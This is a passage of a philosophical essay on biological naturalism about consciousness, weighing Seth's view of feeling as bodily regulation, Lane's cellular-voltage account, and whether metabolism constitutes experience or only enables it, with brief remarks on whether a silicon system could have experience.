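*From cacophony to hierarchy* explains Seth's positive proposal, which is about how a brain regulates a body. To keep an animal alive, its brain has to predict its heart rate, temperature and blood sugar and correct them before they become dangerous. Seth suggests that feelings are how the animal experiences this regulation. Hunger, for example, is a perception of the body's condition that guides the animal towards food. Experiences of the outside world would then depend on the same process of staying alive.

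The proposal more readily explains why some experiences feel good or bad than why a tomato looks red. It also has to explain why so much regulation of the body involves no feeling. Ukachoke (2026), in *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, notes that the brain constantly monitors the level of sodium in the blood, but people don't feel what a particular level is like. Seth could say that regulation is necessary but not sufficient for feeling. He would then need to identify what else distinguishes hunger from the monitoring of sodium.

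Some writers place the connection between feeling and life inside each cell. The biologist Nick Lane looks for the origin of feeling in the voltage that living cells maintain across their membranes. This can be about 150 millivolts across 5 nanometres, a field of 30 million volts per metre. When a cell runs short of fuel or oxygen, the voltage changes and alters thousands of proteins at once, so the whole cell responds to its own condition. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) holds that the causal power that matters requires a material that sustains itself against decay. It contrasts this with integrated information theory, which assigns causal power to a system regardless of what keeps the system going.

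Many memory chips in ordinary computers also store each bit in a form that decays, as an electrical charge that leaks away and has to be restored many times a second. A defender of the metabolic view can answer that the computer gets its power and parts from outside, whereas a cell makes and repairs its own. But a patient may depend on machines for breathing, dialysis and feeding, and their pain is no less real. The defender's claim must therefore be about the metabolism of individual cells, not the independence of the whole organism.

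Biological naturalism has a weak and a strong form, which have different implications for whether organisation alone could constitute experience. In the weak form, living material matters only because nothing else can produce the right organisation, so experience may still consist in that organisation. Campero and colleagues mention that if a silicon duplicate of a human breathed oxygen, it would exhale silicon dioxide, which is sand, so even imitating respiration in another material could be hard. The strong form holds that living material contributes something to experience besides making the organisation possible. Only the strong form implies that a perfect copy of the organisation could lack the experience.

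### Affecting an experience and constituting it

A dentist's anaesthetic can end a toothache by blocking sodium channels. Lack of oxygen changes experience within seconds and soon ends it. These facts show that experience depends on chemistry and metabolism, but nearly every theory predicts them, because blocking the sodium channels also stops the nerve from firing, and depriving the cortex of oxygen also destroys the pattern of interaction. Cutting the power can silence an electric organ even though the melody does not consist in electricity, and experience could likewise depend on chemistry and metabolism without consisting in them.

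To separate the candidates, an experimenter would have to change one while keeping the others fixed. Suppose someone replaced a brain's chemical synapses with electrical contacts and left every neuron's firing exactly as it was. The person would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed, as with a replayed brain or one made of chips. Fields and metabolism raise the same difficulty. We can learn from reports that a physical feature affects the firing that produces them, but not that it affects experience in any other way.

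Differences between experiences provide indirect evidence about which level matters, because a theory of phenomenal character has to explain them. Ukachoke argues that qualia do not arise from metabolic activity, since a quale can appear, change or disappear with a change in neural processing while metabolism stays constant. Metabolism does vary somewhat, because active neurons use more energy, and even if it were constant, it could be necessary for having any experience. But his observation does make metabolism a poor explanation of why red looks different from green. Neurons that respond to red and those that respond to green use the same fuel and much the same transmitters. They differ mainly in how they connect to the eye and the rest of the brain, and in when they fire.

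A biological naturalist can say that the pattern determines which experience a living brain has, while metabolism or chemistry determines whether it has any. On that view, a laptop could have the pattern that distinguishes seeing red from seeing green in a brain and still see neither colour. The pattern would partly constitute the experience of red, but only in a system that also had the biology.
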